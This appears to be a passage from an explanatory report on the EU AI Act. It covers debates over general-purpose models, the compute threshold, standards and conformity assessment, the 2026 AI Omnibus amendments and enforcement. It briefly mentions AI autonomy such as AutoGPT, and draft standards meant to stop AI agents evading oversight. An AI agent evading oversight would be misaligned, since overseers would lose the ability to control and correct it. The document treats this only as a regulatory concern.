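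Muller and Dignum also wrote differently about losing control of AI. Muller treated machine autonomy as a regulatory problem in its own right, whereas Dignum turned the discussion to the people and companies in charge. Muller cited the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. She described AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs that let GPT-4 set and carry out its own subtasks, and suggested that such autonomy might need additional requirements. She did not predict a catastrophe, and noted that AI with general human-level abilities did not exist.

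### The case for regulating uses, and the final talks

Industry groups wanted most duties to fall on those who use AI for high-risk purposes. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers, said that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". DIGITALEUROPE, another industry association, responded to Parliament's vote in *'A text we can work with'* (2023), saying it was right that "deployers of high-risk uses should have most of the obligations". The argument has force because an employer that uses AI in hiring knows which job it is filling and what happens to rejected applicants, while the model's developer does not.

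In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further in a joint paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They argued that the risks lie in applications of AI, not in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. They did not want sanctions at first, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed their position to pressure from the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

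The CV example shows the weakness of leaving developers to codes of conduct. If the model scores women lower because of patterns in its training text, the small firm may discover this by testing. It can then adjust the scores or change supplier, but only the developer can correct the model for every customer at once.

Dignum opposed the three governments' plan. She co-signed an open letter to their leaders on 26 November, the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the institute's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, had written. The signatories said that codes of conduct, even mandatory ones, were insufficient and often ineffective. They argued that it was unclear who would monitor the codes, and that companies that risked not investing in a strong code would gain an advantage over those that complied. Different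 codes would also create inconsistent standards, which would make compliance more expensive. The signatories urged approval of the Act "in its original form", although the original draft had no rules for foundation models. They later asked for a compromise that kept the Act's ambition, but did not say which duties developers should have.

The letter indicates that Dignum opposed self-regulation, but she did not write it, and it is less specific than Muller's brief. There is no known separate statement by her on foundation models during the final talks or on the adopted rules in 2024, though such comments may exist.

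### The adopted rules

Two days after the letter, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union circulated a compromise in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It still contained a rule close to Muller's proposal. The provider of a general-purpose system would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements if a deployer could use the system directly for at least one high-risk purpose. The draft also required an evaluation of every general-purpose model.

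Articles 51 to 55 of the adopted Act contain no such rule for foreseeable high-risk uses, and only providers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to evaluate them. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers must also give basic documentation to firms that build on their models. The firm with the CV software therefore receives information about the model's capabilities and limits, but it has to make its own product meet the high-risk requirements. If the model is open source and poses no systemic risk, the developer doesn't have to supply that documentation. Gstrein and colleagues explain that lawmakers assumed the information would be available anyway.

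Muller thus got what she wanted on documentation but not on logging or oversight. The public summary of training content provides some of the transparency Dignum wanted. These articles do not require developers to make individual outputs explainable, and they do not provide for audits of deployers. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

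The stricter duties depend mainly on how much computation is used to train a model. The presidency's compromise had set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and the final law lowered it to 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. Doubling the data raises this to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks.

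The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It therefore applies to some of the concentrated power that worried Dignum and Muller, although neither had proposed sorting models by computing power. It also doesn't distinguish between news and medicine. The extra duties normally don't apply to a smaller model that gives medical advice, but they do apply to a larger one even if people only use it to summarise articles. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and must update the threshold when technical progress requires it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

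## Standards, outside checks and enforcement, 2022 to 2026

A small firm that builds CV-sorting software on another company's language model has to show that its product meets the high-risk requirements. In 2022 ALLAI objected to letting most providers check this themselves. In 2025 the Commission's main reason for postponing the high-risk duties was that standards and national authorities were late.

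### How a provider shows compliance

The firm starts from a requirement in the Act, such as Article 9, which requires it to reduce the risks of its software until the remaining risk is acceptable, given the state of the art. The Act sets no limit on how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject, and does not specify who must judge whether that number is acceptable.

A harmonised standard can fill this gap. In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) compare such standards to officially approved manuals. A standard on risk management could specify to whom a risk must be acceptable, which experts should judge it, and when to consult the people affected. A firm may ignore the standard and interpret the law itself, but then it loses the presumption of compliance and has to persuade an inspector that it complies.

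In food safety, a standard can set a limit for lead in parts per million, and a laboratory can measure it. Pouget and colleagues think the experts writing the AI standards are unlikely to produce similar numbers, because AI has so many different uses and the experts don't have decades of experience to draw on. They expect the standards to set out procedures that rely on expert judgement. Two firms could therefore follow the same standard and reach different conclusions about similar software.

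The CV firm then does its own conformity assessment. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the software before it goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state. Article 43 lets providers of these systems assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards, so finishing the standards will reduce the number of outside checks. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's assessment procedure.

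Once the software is on sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, order corrections or take the product off the market. It can fine the firm up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; for a small firm, the maximum is the lower of the two. Public officials might not examine the software until it has been used to reject thousands of applicants.

### ALLAI's demand for outside assessment

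In its 2022 papers, ALLAI asked for third-party assessment of all high-risk systems. Muller repeated this in her written evidence to the Bundestag's digital committee, dated 25 September, the day before its hearing. Muller and Schöppl noted that the draft contained much text on notified bodies but required them for hardly any Annex III uses. They feared that, because the requirements were so complex, self-assessment could become a checklist on which "a simple 'yes' or 'no'" was enough.

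The CV firm, for example, could compare men with women, never look at applicants over fifty, and still truthfully say it had examined its data for bias. An outside assessor might notice the omission and wouldn't lose a sale by pointing it out. But providers normally choose and pay their notified body, which gives that body some reason to be lenient too.

The main argument against ALLAI's demand is that there are too few assessors. In 2021 the Commission defended self-assessment partly by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. Later events support this argument. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text of the AI Omnibus, acknowledges that member states were late in setting up their assessment arrangements. It therefore allows bodies already approved under EU product laws to assess high-risk AI in the products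 those laws cover, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. It also lets applicants for approval under several laws use a single procedure.

This shortage arose even though the Act requires few outside assessments. Under ALLAI's rule, every provider of software for sorting CVs, grading exams or scoring borrowers would have had to wait for one too. A large company could probably manage the wait and pay the fee, but a firm with one product might run out of money. An assessor would also need standards, without which it would be no better placed than the firm to decide what risk is acceptable.

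These are reasons to introduce outside assessment gradually, but they don't justify relying on self-assessment forever. Outside assessment could perhaps start with policing and asylum, where mistakes are serious and the people affected have little power to contest them. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend it to the other uses in Annex III without a new law, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. ALLAI lost the argument over the starting point, but the Commission can still use this power to move towards ALLAI's position.

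### Who writes the standards, and who supervises

In their answers to the Bundestag, Muller and Schöppl called standardisation "heavily industry dominated", because other groups either had no access to the standards bodies or could not afford to take part. They recommended revising the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation to make room for academics, small firms and civil society.

The process Pouget and colleagues describe supports this complaint. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who do this work. The experts usually have to join a national committee that charges a fee, and they may not reveal the contents of working drafts. An AI company can treat the time and travel as a business expense, while a charity for disabled jobseekers has to find the money. As safeguards, consumer groups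 and trade unions have certain rights to participate, some with EU funding; national bodies comment and vote on the drafts; and the Commission checks the result before giving it legal effect.

The stakes are higher than in most technical committees because someone has to decide how much risk of unfair rejection a jobseeker should bear. Engineers have no special authority on that question. Wider participation would improve the decision, though it could slow agreement.

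CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's 30 April 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards. By that May, according to media reports cited by Pouget and colleagues, most were due shortly after August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were supposed to apply, and would cover only part of the requirements. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* still listed key standards as drafts, including provisions on limiting an AI agent's access rights and preventing it from evading oversight. The Act lets the Commission issue "common specifications" instead, but by July 2025 it had not publicly signalled any plan to do so.

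Muller and Schöppl thought that having many national authorities could make supervision scattered and hard to manage, while having a single one could make it ineffective. They wanted unions and other civil society groups to have seats on the European AI Board, with expert advisers from fields such as law, psychology and healthcare. The adopted Act did not do this. Such groups can advise through separate bodies but have no vote on the Board.

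### The case for the AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a programme to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* links the programme to Mario Draghi's report on Europe's competitiveness. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI, Legislative Legitimacy and the Dynamics of AI*, Casey and Colonna (2026) also identify economic growth, competitiveness and simpler regulation as the concerns behind it.

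The practical case for postponement was good because, without standards, guidance or functioning national authorities, firms would have had to guess what the law required and might have paid for the same work twice. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli drew on her experience as a negotiator of the AI Act and said she thought the member states' delays were an even bigger factor than the late standards. That makes the postponement look less like a favour to industry, but it also means that governments benefited from their own failure to prepare.

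Caroli criticised the Commission for tying the postponement to its other amendments. A separate change to the dates might have passed within a couple of months. By putting everything in one package, the Commission pressed Parliament and the Council to accept the rest before 2 August 2026, when the original duties were due to begin. Such bundling had become common. The Commission proposed ten omnibus packages in 2025, on subjects from the environment to defence, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

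### The lab's two papers

Much of the AI Policy Lab's work since it opened in 2024 concerns AI policy in general. The lab and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, launched a research roadmap meant to narrow the gap between research and policymaking, according to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Two of the lab's papers are about the change in European priorities that led to the AI Omnibus.

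Dignum wrote *AI first to purpose first* with Rachele Carli, Petter Ericson, Tatjana Titareva and Jason Tucker. Carli's page on the Umeå University website dates it to 2025. The paper criticises the European Commission's "AI First" strategy, which encourages companies and public bodies to consider AI as a possible solution when they make strategic decisions. In the abstract, which the AI Policy Lab published on its website, the five argue that the strategy puts acceleration and economic competitiveness above democratic values, benefit to society and human-centred innovation.

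The argument is broader than regulation, but it has a consequence for conformity assessment. An employer that started from purpose would first ask what is wrong with its hiring and whether ranking software would help. Conformity assessment begins after that decision, when the software already exists, and checks only whether it is safe enough to sell. Muller and Dignum had similarly warned in 2021 that the high-risk category could make contested uses seem normal.

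Carli, Titareva and Dignum discuss the amendments in *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus' Impact on the EU AI Act: Simplification or Dilution?* They call the Act's adoption a milestone in the EU's pursuit of trustworthy, human-centric AI, and see the law as an effort to base innovation on fundamental rights. Each amendment can reasonably be judged against that aim. It is simplification if it saves firms paperwork while leaving people equally protected, and dilution if people lose protection.

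Others disagreed about the amendments. Svenskt Näringsliv represents Swedish businesses, which stood to save money. Its *Opportunity to Improve the AI Act* (2026) welcomed the changes as a chance to make the law clear and proportionate while keeping a high level of protection. The Polish foreign policy institute PISM, in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, saw the package as a concession to pressure from the United States and its technology companies, and thought it could even harm European firms. The legal scholars De Gregorio and Ruschemeier, in *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?*, considered the worry about dilution legitimate.

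### The amendments as adopted

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline that had worried Caroli.

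The AI Act's duties for Annex III uses now begin 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products 12 months later. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards and other support, but the legislators chose fixed dates, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records. Firms can now plan for a set date, and slow standards bodies cannot postpone the law further. But if the standards are still missing in 2027, firms will again face a deadline without them.

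A jobseeker whom the software rejects before December 2027 loses the protection the high-risk duties would have given. For some systems the loss will last longer, because a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The delay dilutes the law by giving providers more time to qualify for this exemption. Software changes often, so many providers will lose the exemption through a significant redesign, but the rule also gives them a reason to avoid one. Muller and Dignum had asked in 2021 for the law to cover AI already in use.

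Providers can exempt a system from the high-risk rules if its use is on the Act's high-risk list but it poses no significant risk. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring providers to register these systems. Parliament and the Council restored the requirement but shortened the form. Journalists and researchers can still find out that a provider has exempted a system, and authorities can request the assessment behind that decision. The change is almost entirely a simplification, although outsiders may learn less from a shorter entry.

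The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level. A company could probably comply by offering a short course that teaches people little. The change does less damage for high-risk systems, because a separate article still requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

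ALLAI had asked the legislators to delete the permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. Instead, they extended it beyond providers of high-risk systems to cover deployers of those systems and the providers and deployers of other AI. A city could, for example, check whether its software for assessing permit applications treats one ethnic group worse than another. Parliament and the Council restored the condition that the processing be strictly necessary. Anyone relying on the permission must also show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. "Dilution" doesn't describe the change well, because it weakens privacy somewhat but makes discrimination easier to find.

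**AI in products.** Under the Omnibus, the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Muller and Schöppl had criticised a similar arrangement for aviation and cars, because AI in those sectors would escape the requirements until someone amended the sector's own rules. The deadline for machinery partly answers their objection. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law offers equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. It may not lower the overall level of protection, but whether that level is maintained will depend on how the Commission judges equivalence.

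The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only improves convenience or performance does not have a safety function, and the provider's stated purpose determines its function. But a component whose failure endangers people still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

The new ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images makes the Act stricter. It applies to systems built for this purpose and to those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators had declined ALLAI's request to classify high-risk systems by reasonably foreseeable use, but they used much the same idea to decide which systems providers may not sell.

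The amendments weaken the Act more than the word "simplification" suggests, mostly through the delay and the exemption for older systems. But Parliament and the Council removed two of the proposal's weaker points, and the requirements for the CV firm will be largely unchanged when they begin to apply.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models, and the Omnibus has enlarged the role of the Commission's AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes the clarification of the office's supervisory role as a central part of the reform.

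The AI Office now generally supervises an AI system if the same company, or another in its group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It would therefore normally oversee a model developer's own chatbot, while the small CV firm, which uses someone else's model, would answer to a national authority. The AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For the systems it supervises, it can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines, including periodic penalties until the company complies. If a national authority asks it to act, it must say within four months whether it will, and explain any refusal.

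This should reduce the scattering of responsibility that Muller and Schöppl feared, at least for the largest companies. BISI, a British think tank, still expected in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* that uneven enforcement would let companies exploit differences between member states. The new arrangement also creates a possible conflict of interest. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment that a system supervised by the AI Office needs before sale. If the system later causes harm, the Commission may have to investigate a product it had approved. EU legislators told the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but did not set a number.

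Some duties towards the public already apply. The transparency rules, which cover chatbots among others, took effect on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *What the EU does*, deepfakes now need a visible label. Providers of generative AI already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to its output. The CV firm, however, has another year to complete its conformity assessment, and until then no authority can fine it for not completing it.
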